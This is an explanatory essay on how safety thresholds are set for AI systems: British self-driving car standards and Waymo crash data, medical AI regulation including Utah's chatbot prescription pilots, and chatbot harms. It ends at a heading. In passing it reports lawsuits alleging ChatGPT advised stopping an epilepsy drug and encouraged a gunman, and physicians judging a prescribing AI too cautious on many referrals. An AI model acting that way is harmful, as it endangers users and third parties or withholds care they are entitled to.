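The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on reforming the law, spent four years reviewing the rules for self-driving vehicles and reported in January 2022. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft principles, recounts the three standards they asked people to choose from:

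1. to match a competent and careful human driver
2. to match a human who never has an accident that is their own fault
3. to beat the average human driver overall

Everyone who replied agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions did not choose between their views and instead recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard, which left the decision to an elected politician.

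The government then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, and 56 percent of those who answered its consultation agreed, while 39 percent did not. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet even this one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made this standard the minimum. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them.

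One of the two aims can be met without the other. Careful self-driving cars could be safer per mile without making the roads safer overall, if cheap rides and empty cars travelling between fares added enough traffic. The Act's wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", also left ministers free to set a higher standard, and in June 2025 they asked for evidence on whether they should.

Of the 80 replies, 65 came from organisations. Eleven came from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers, seven from developers or manufacturers, and none from a disability group. According to the department's summary of the replies, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), some of those who wanted a higher standard thought that matching careful human drivers would mean accepting today's road deaths, and that the public would expect much more of a machine. Their suggestions included requiring the cars to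 be ten times safer than human drivers, or "vision zero", the policy of aiming for no road deaths. Opponents of a higher standard warned of longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies, and one feared that an overly cautious car would annoy drivers behind it.

### What 84 people thought of "careful and competent"

Ministers also paid for six workshops. The London consultancy DG Cities and two partners ran them in Leicester, in Stirling and around the Norfolk village of Acle. The 84 participants met in separate groups of drivers and non-drivers. Facilitators gave them road casualty figures, let them question an expert, and asked them to sort scenarios and types of evidence.

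In workshops described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging self-driving vehicles rose from 38 percent to 73 percent. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 45 percent to 17 percent. The report warns that the sample doesn't represent the country, but a change that large among people who had time to think is still useful evidence.

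Participants accepted careful and competent driving as the benchmark only once they understood it as better than average, and they still disagreed about how high a standard it set. Facilitators had shown them a graph that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, with the average driver below the top. Some non-drivers in Stirling wanted the cars to match or beat the top 5 percent of drivers, while another participant thought half of all drivers were already careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought most drivers met that standard. Several people wanted to tie the phrase to something they could picture, such as a driving instructor or the advanced driving test.

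The workshop report recommends telling the public that the benchmark matches only "the very best drivers". Under the draft principles, however, any human data that companies use for comparison should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", as plenty of people are on most days. So workshop participants probably supported a stricter standard than the one ministers later proposed.

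When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose crash data from real use. Leicester's non-drivers said they would distrust information from the companies. Several thought they would demand much less proof once the cars had become familiar.

### Why ministers stopped there

The Department for Transport's draft, published in June 2026, sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and gives ten principles, most of which describe conduct. The vehicles should obey the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, respond to the emergency services and stay within the conditions they were designed for. The sixth principle says they should improve road safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a fleet that saved motorists at the expense of cyclists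 would not comply.

The consultation paper cites an earlier DG Cities survey, which found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support for self-driving vehicles. Ministers still rejected a higher standard, mainly because authorisation would take longer and people would wait longer for safer roads. A draft UN regulation uses the careful and competent driver as its standard, so a higher British one would add requirements for companies that had already met the international ones.

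Industry added, correctly, that nobody had given a measurable definition of a level above "careful and competent". But this is a weak reason to prefer the lower bar, because nobody has defined "careful and competent" either, and the department's own call for evidence produced no clear definition.

The case against a numerical target is stronger. Two people, one responding to the call for evidence and one in a workshop, had suggested a rule such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Officials replied that British trials would be too small to give statistically significant results for some years, that crash rates vary by road type, and that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. The minister must also decide before the cars have driven enough to establish a crash rate.

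These are all reasons not to make self-driving cars meet a numerical safety threshold before they are allowed on the road. They are much weaker reasons not to set one for the annual report on the whole fleet's safety that the Act requires, because by then the crashes will have happened and officials could count them. The same government has promised to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65 percent by 2035, so it doesn't object to road safety targets in general.

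The draft sets no numerical threshold. It relies instead on an assumption, stated in the consultation paper, that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such a driver. This is reasonable for people. Someone who handles a junction well in a 40-minute driving test can also be relied on to recognise a child in a Halloween costume, because both depend on the same understanding. Software may handle the junction perfectly but fail to recognise the child, and every car with that software will fail in the same way. Respondents to the call for evidence raised this risk of cars being consistently wrong in particular situations. Behavioural tests therefore need to include many unusual scenarios to be as informative about a car as they are about a learner driver.

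### The UN regulation, and Britain after September

The UN regulation on automated driving took about ten years to write. It asks manufacturers for a safety case instead of setting a single numerical performance limit, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, record data in every vehicle and keep reporting on performance after launch.

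A UN forum in Geneva approved identical rules for self-driving cars in two votes on 24 June 2026, one under a 1958 agreement and the other under a 1998 agreement. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. That agreement lets a vehicle approved in one country be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong instead to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition, and were among the 13 countries that voted under it (both counts are from CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026)).

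The rules are not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It becomes law for them after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 countries) object. UN News had expected this to take about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

International alignment was one of the main reasons for rejecting a higher British safety threshold, but countries that use the phrase "careful and competent driver" don't yet agree on what it means. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, while Britain is working from everyday driving behaviour. In May 2026 Britain proposed that the UN guidance should let each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept, either by modelling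 a reference driver or by listing behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would then report in a common format, but the level of safety could still vary considerably between them.

Britain's consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government appears not to have published a decision since. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The law firm CMS (2026) expects the full system, including authorisation, to be in place in the second half of 2027.

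The argument in London has meanwhile moved from crash rates to jobs and local control, which a stricter safety standard would not address. In September, the British company Wayve began carrying robotaxi passengers with a safety driver on board. The GMB union called the same day for a slower rollout to protect taxi and private hire drivers, as O'Malley recounts in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (2026). In October, the London Assembly's transport committee published a report complaining that central government sets the timetable for London's streets and the city has too little say, according to Wolmar's summary in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026).

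### How many miles would prove it

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a car must drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Americans at the time had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles. Call that rate F. If a self-driving car were exactly as deadly, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be about e^(−Fn), which shrinks as the miles add up. To be 95 percent confident that the car is better than that, one needs a run so long that a car with the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death. For any confidence level C, this gives

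n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

With C at 0.95, the numerator is about 3.0, and dividing it by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. In Britain, which has about half as many deaths per mile, the same proof would take about 600 million miles, which supports the department's view that its pilots can't settle the matter.

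These figures apply only if there are no deaths. One death raises the American requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. If a car really is 20 percent better than human drivers, showing this takes about 11 billion miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its growth at about 50 million miles a quarter, so it must have passed RAND's 275 million in July. But its record includes deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another of the vehicles. The Waymo was hardly to blame, but RAND's benchmark counts every death regardless of fault. The benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways.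 Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles.

Injury rates can be tested much sooner than death rates because injuries are much more common. The human rate in Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a car needs only about 800,000 miles without one to show that it does at least as well. Relying on injuries assumes that a car which avoids them also avoids deaths in proportion. That is plausible, but a car could be excellent at avoiding low-speed bumps and still have a rare, lethal flaw.

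### Waymo's record against the candidates

Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, show that its cars had an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is 95 percent, based on about three crashes compared with 57 expected for human drivers. If Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is very likely above 85 percent, even allowing for chance.

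Outside groups have checked parts of Waymo's safety record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS, the insurers' research body, found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. The headline *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) suggests that Waymo did worse in Austin. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries with Waymo than with human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they come from claimants and insurers, who have money at stake. However, both studies used mileage figures from Waymo.

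Waymo is safer than the average driver on every measure here, but whether it meets the threshold of four to five times as safe depends on which crashes one counts. It is about three times as safe by IIHS's figures, 5.6 times by its own injury figures, and about 20 times for serious injuries. If a law required cars to be "five times safer" without naming the harm, Waymo would pass on some of these measures and fail on others.

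Empty miles also complicate comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This makes Waymo's injury rate look better by comparison. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82 percent to about 64 percent. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so a fair figure lies somewhere between 64 and 82 percent.

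The closest evidence on how a careful and competent driver would perform comes from Waymo's computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the road. In a 2022 study, Waymo researchers simulated real fatal crashes from Arizona, with the model driver and then Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to react. The model driver avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 percent. A company's simulated test of its own software is weak proof, but the method shows that a regulator could quantify careful and competent driving.

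If Waymo's American safety results carried over to British roads, requiring self-driving cars to be several times safer than human drivers would delay Waymo only briefly, but it would hold back newer companies that had driven too few miles to show that they met this standard. Ministers who wanted competition, or a successful British company, could reasonably object to that, but their objection would not be about safety.

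### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, estimates how the delay that worries ministers would affect road deaths. It compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer, under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every case, and in some cases hundreds of thousands more over decades, because the cars start saving some lives sooner and improve faster when more of them are driving.

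The advice is hard to follow literally, because nobody could tell that a car was 10 percent safer. By the method of RAND's earlier study, proving it from data on deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes the public will keep accepting the crashes. Suppose 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year and self-driving cars do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 75 percent safer would save 3,000. If the safer car is ten years away, launching the less safe one now would save 4,000 lives before then. But the less safe car would be involved in 3,600 deaths a year, about ten every day. If anger over those deaths delayed the safer car by 16 months, the delay would cancel out the 4,000 lives saved.

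Kalra and Groves would reply that this leaves out how much the cars improve through early driving. If early driving made the better car available three years sooner, it would save nearly 12,000 lives, and the backlash would have to last almost four years to cancel that gain. So the case for launching early depends on how angry people get and for how long, and nobody has measured either.

Only 11 percent of the Americans whom Shariff and colleagues surveyed would ride in a car that was 10 percent safer than average, so an early fleet might have too few passengers. After a Waymo collided with a motorbike on London's Old Kent Road in June 2026, a photograph spread online and many people took it as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous (O'Malley, *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain…*, 2026), although a single crash can't establish a crash rate.

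Californians took about 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, by Hubbard's count, more than in any month before, despite years of publicity about crashes. When the state suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023, over an accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, Waymo kept its own. The backlash ended one company's service but left the technology on the road, so it was much milder than the kind that would undermine RAND's case for allowing cars that are only 10 percent safer than human drivers. But California has never tried that policy, because Waymo's cars were far more than 10 percent safer, by the company's own figures.

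The British workshops suggest that crashes would damage public acceptance most when the car makes a mistake no attentive person would make. When shown a collision, participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. A fleet could therefore meet that standard over a hundred million miles and still seem to fail it each time somebody was hurt.

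## Medical AI and the evidence required before sale

British ministers left a crash rate out of their draft safety standard for self-driving cars partly because the cars had not yet driven far enough in Britain for anyone to measure one. Makers of medical AI rarely have this problem because they can run their software on thousands of old scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed, and count its mistakes before anyone relies on it. Someone still has to decide which mistakes matter most and how many are too many.

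### How a device reaches the American market

The FDA first considers a product's intended use, which is what the company claims the product does and for whom. One program might measure a heart chamber on an ultrasound image, and another might use the same image to diagnose heart failure. A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a wrong measurement. The agency sorts devices by risk into three classes, from Class I (such as tongue depressors) to Class III (such as pacemakers). Most AI devices are in Class II. Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms was in Class III until 2020, when the FDA moved it to Class II.

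Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. The company usually doesn't have to show that patients live longer. This keeps review fairly quick, but the value of a clearance depends on the quality of the predicate. If each new product can be slightly worse than the last on some measure, the tenth could be much worse than the first.

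A product with no predicate, meaning no similar device already legally on the market, needs more evidence. Class III devices go through premarket approval, usually with clinical trials, while new kinds of products with modest risk can use the de novo route. The FDA used that route in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor reading them. The company's trial enrolled 900 patients and set its thresholds in advance. The software had to detect more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it. It detected 87 percent and cleared 91 percent.

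IDx-DR therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease, and the FDA still judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. That makes sense because about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so their alternative was often no examination. The same miss rate would look much worse in a clinic where a specialist already examined everybody. The FDA's benefit–risk judgement depends on what care patients would otherwise get, so it is hard to express as one number for all products.

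AI software also changes after it goes on sale, and a company that retrained its program could need a new clearance each time. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes a company expects to make, the tests each must pass, and what could go wrong. For example, a company that wants its lung cancer software to work with a new brand of scanner might commit to releasing the retrained version only if it still finds at least 92 percent of tumours in scans that weren't used to train it. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. Every change has to stay within the software's intended use, so a plan can't cover turning a lung program into a heart program.

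### Where patients' acceptance of risk counts

The FDA's benefit–risk judgement can formally include patient preference information, which is evidence about which trade-offs between benefits and harms patients would accept. Submitting it is voluntary. Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* dates the current guidance to 30 March 2026, when it replaced a version from August 2016. According to Exponent (2026), a consultancy, the new version explicitly covers 510(k) and de novo applications, as well as decisions about enforcement after sale.

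Citeline's *Final Guidance Encourages Use Of Patient Preference In Device Applications* reported that, under the earlier guidance, patient preferences could help a product that missed the FDA's usual threshold for safety and effectiveness. Something similar had already happened in 2015 with the Maestro, an obesity implant. Its trial missed its main weight-loss target, but the FDA approved the device after paying for a survey in which some patients said they would accept its risks for the weight loss it offered.

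No AI device appears to have been cleared because of a study asking patients what risks they would accept. The 510(k) route is probably the main reason, since a company that only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed gains little from such a study. The 2026 guidance could change that. These studies come closer to measuring risk acceptance than any of the polls that compare countries, because they ask people about a particular harm that they themselves would bear. But the company usually designs and pays for the study, and it can leave an unfavourable one out of its application.

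### Fewer missed cancers, more false alarms

Patient preferences could make the most difference for screening tools. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 of them have cancer. The software now in use finds 80 percent of the cancers and raises a false alarm for 7 percent of healthy women. A new program finds 90 percent but raises a false alarm for 10 percent.

| Per 10,000 women | Current software | New software |
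|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 48 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms | 696 | 994 |

The new program finds six more cancers than its predicate but raises 298 more false alarms, or about 50 for each extra cancer. Each false alarm means another visit, some anxious days and occasionally a biopsy. Neither this comparison nor more testing of the software can show whether finding the extra cancers is worth the extra false alarms.

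Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) asked 479 American women a similar question in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*. Sixty-three percent thought 500 or more false alarms per life saved were reasonable, and 37 percent would tolerate 10,000 or more. If one in five of the extra cancers found meant a life saved, the new program would cause about 250 false alarms per life saved, and most of those women would accept it. If only one in twenty did, it would cause about 1,000, and the survey does not show whether a majority would accept that many.

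The two programs might be the same software. The software scores each scan, and the company chooses the score above which a woman is called back. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but worries more healthy women. Patients in 43 countries disagreed about this choice when Busch and colleagues asked them, so no single cut-off will suit everyone. But better technology can sometimes avoid the trade-off. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with almost no increase in false alarms.

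### How many errors people will forgive

Doctors and other hospital staff seem to accept fewer mistakes from AI than from each other. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of radiology employees at a Copenhagen hospital, taken after software for knee arthritis misclassified its first patient there. On average, they would accept an error rate of 6.8 percent from AI and 11.3 percent from humans. That ratio of about 1.7 is far below the four to five that people in Tianjin wanted from self-driving cars. The survey covered one department and a low-risk diagnosis, so the smaller ratio may reflect the low risk as much as the people who answered.

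Patients can prefer a human even when the accuracy is the same. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. Forty percent signed up when a human would do it, and 26 percent when a computer would. The students were making a real choice, although a stress test carries hardly any physical risk. In the same paper, resistance faded when AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

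A doctor's supervision seems to matter more than almost anything else researchers have tested. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,027 Danes chose between imaginary hospitals whose AI systems differed in several ways. Whether a physician kept final responsibility accounted for 47 percent of the weight in their choices, and how well the system could explain itself accounted for 27 percent. Those shares depend partly on the options offered, and accuracy would probably have counted for more if the study had included a dangerously inaccurate system. Still, the American experiment by Bracic and colleagues also found that a clinician's presence helps.

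None of this shows that a supervising doctor makes the AI safer. A doctor who approves 200 recommendations a day may stop reading them. A rule that requires a human signature could therefore satisfy patients but do little for their safety, so regulators have good reason to measure how well the doctor and the software perform together.

### The United States, Europe and Japan

On 6 January 2026, the FDA loosened its oversight of some software by revising its guidance on decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians, and on low-risk wellness products. According to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the main changes are that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, and will give less scrutiny to wellness products that take readings such as blood glucose. Such a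 wellness product can still come back under FDA oversight if a company advertises it for a disease.

Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation", and that the agency issued them without asking for public comment. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the revisions as a shift towards deregulation, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes more flexibility in some areas but no wholesale revision. Either way, the difference for patients could be considerable, because a hospital may adopt a program that nobody outside the company has checked.

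On paper, European device law is stricter about software. Most programs that inform a diagnosis or treatment need a check by a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products, and their risk class rises with the harm a wrong answer could do. The AI Act will add duties, but the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The change took effect in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

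Medical device companies nearly won a larger concession. In March the Parliament backed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter obligations (IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes the amendment), and the Commission's health department had separately proposed removing AI devices from the high-risk rules altogether. The final deal exempted machinery but not medical devices, though it allows the EU to limit duties that device law already covers. Europe therefore delayed its rules but kept them mostly as strict, whereas the FDA reduced the evidence it requires for some products.

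Japan still requires approval but lets companies meet the requirement in stages. Since 2020, companies have been able to agree with regulators, before a device goes on sale, on changes they may make later, much as American companies can. Since late 2023, software makers have also been able to win approval in two steps. A company might first win approval for a program that measures lung scarring accurately, begin selling it, and later submit evidence that the measurements help doctors treat patients. Companies must eventually provide much the same evidence, but patients use the product before all the evidence exists.

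### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah is trying staged permission for a riskier use, prescription renewal. On the same day as the FDA's revisions, the state announced that a chatbot made by Doctronic could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah waived its own rules for a year but can't waive the federal ones. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

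The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses, and then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, but the list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners and antidepressants. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and those harmed can still sue.

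Physician review decreases as Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot in Utah advances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. They check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then only 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes less review in the second phase, when physicians would check only 10 percent of cases.

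The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that it must reach to advance. Utah did set scores for its next company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 percent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

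Doctronic's first five months of results would not have met that mark. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and the figure rose to 97 percent when approval by either physician counted as a success. This method could raise the figure but not lower it, because no second physician reviewed the approved cases. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, makes a fairer point in the company's favour: physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

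The system also passed 28 percent of cases to a physician, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31 percent of those (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Because the physicians work for Doctronic, the state has started an independent review.

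Even a perfect first phase would be weak evidence about rare harms. By the same arithmetic as for self-driving cars, if none of 250 patients is seriously injured, one can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1.2 percent, or one patient in 83. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases is seriously injured, the limit falls to about one in 400. The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for vitamin tablets but matters a great deal for a blood thinner, which could make a patient with a new stomach ulcer bleed badly. Only a small share of the 1,250 would be taking a blood thinner.

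The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for an immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement and that "financial motivations" had overridden safety. Utah refused, but it set up a working group with the board, tightened its requirements on health records, clarified who is liable and took at least one drug off the list.

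By October Utah was expanding its use of AI prescribing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can issue a first prescription for acne. Physicians approve its prescriptions in advance for only 100 patients, compared with Doctronic's 250, although starting a treatment is a bigger step than renewing one. The risk is lower in other ways, since the app can choose only from a fixed list of creams and similar treatments, for adults without severe acne. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned of "scope creep", in which a cautious first approval leads to much wider uses that get less scrutiny. Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, which is quick enough to take that warning seriously.

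### Patients, companies and costs

Patients' attitudes do not seem to have led Utah to relax its rules, since the agreement does not schedule a customer survey until the third phase, after most human review has ended. That survey measures satisfaction. The experiments suggest that patients especially value a physician who keeps responsibility, which is the safeguard the pilot is designed to reduce.

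Industry's part is easier to trace. Doctronic brought the proposal to the state. Several bills to license AI medical services elsewhere follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank started by a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The institute's health policy director says doctors object because they fear for their income. That may be partly true, but it has no bearing on whether renewing a blood thinner without an examination is safe.

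Utah officials told Fortune (2026) that the pilot would cut costs, prevent lapses in medication and relieve doctors in rural areas. All but five of the state's counties have areas without enough primary care doctors. Patients' risk acceptance could matter here, because someone who would otherwise go without blood pressure tablets may sensibly accept a risk that a patient with a good family doctor would refuse. The company calls repeat use "off the charts", but those patients had all chosen the service.

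Comparisons between countries also suggest that public attitudes are not the main cause. Americans are far more worried about AI in daily life than Japanese people are, yet American regulators have loosened their requirements more openly than Japanese regulators have. General worry may be a poor measure of attitudes to medical AI, but patients in North America and Asia were about equally positive about medical AI, so those attitudes can't explain why one country drops a check and another keeps it. The FDA's stated aim of cutting regulation, and a revision made without public comment, explain the difference better.

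## Chatbots and the rules written after they spread

Utah had to waive its licensing rules before Doctronic's chatbot could renew a prescription, but ChatGPT could give advice about the same drugs without any state waiver. In 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the drug that was keeping their daughter alive, and so in effect practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

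### How chatbots spread without a threshold

The law regulates advice much more loosely than prescribing. OpenAI needed no permit from any American or European regulator when it opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

Harm from a chatbot is also harder to see than a robotaxi crash, which leaves a damaged car and a police report. A conversation leaves a log that the user and the company can read, and any injury comes later, through something a person does. Even a death is hard to attribute to a chatbot. If a chatbot with a billion users had no effect on suicide, and its users died by suicide at the world's average rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 250 of them would still die that way every day. To find the chatbot's effect, a researcher would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it, and such people are now hard to find in many countries.

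Officials also had little reason to step in while people were choosing chatbots for themselves, mostly at home and often free of charge.

### Whether use shows acceptance

Chauncey Starr's reasoning about skiing implies that people who use a chatbot every day have shown that they accept its risks. This inference is reasonable for an adult who uses one to plan meals, but it works badly for people who don't know the risks, can't easily stop, or are too young to decide.

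Chatbot users have no figure like the crashes per million miles that a robotaxi passenger can look up, and they may have heard only reassurance. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety, some of them to parents. According to the complaints, the misleading assurances included the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. If that is right, a parent who allowed the app because of its rating agreed to a smaller risk than the child faced.

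Heavy use is even harder to interpret. If a chatbot makes some users dependent, the people it harms most may also use it most, and a researcher who measured support by hours of use would count them as its strongest supporters. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 60 percent had used AI and more than 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. Some of them may have been exaggerating, but the answer seems to reflect loneliness more than a considered view of risk. In most countries a 14-year-old can't take out a loan because lawmakers don't trust children to weigh the consequences, so it would be odd to assume that a child who opens a chatbot app has weighed its risks.

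Chatbots may also endanger people other than their users. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman's use of ChatGPT does not show what risk his victims would have accepted.

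Chatbot use is better evidence of what risks adults accept today than it was in 2023, because anyone who follows the news has heard about the lawsuits. But the news covers individual deaths, and users can't tell from those whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### Italy uses its privacy law

The first European regulator to restrict chatbots used a personal data law. Replika, an app that gives each user a "virtual friend", had been available since 2017 when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it on 2 February 2023 to suspend its service in Italy, citing risks to children (both dates are from Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025)). Replika's developer, Luka, said it excluded minors, but it had no way of checking anyone's age until that day.

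The Garante then restricted ChatGPT on 30 March, ten days after a data leak involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, which AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) describes. The order's grounds also included false information about people and the lack of any age filter on a service meant for over-13s, as Garante Privacy (2024) recounts in its later decision. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it would change, and it blocked Italian users in the meantime, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the authority offered to lift the restriction if OpenAI made the required changes by 30 April. The service returned on 28 April.

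Privacy law let the Garante act at once, but it is not well suited to protecting children. The authority could ask whether Luka had a lawful reason to hold a child's messages. It had no measure of how often the chatbot's replies harmed children, and the law didn't require one. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and ordered further changes. Garante Privacy's *AI* mentions that a court challenge to the decision was pending.

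### Lawsuits over children's deaths

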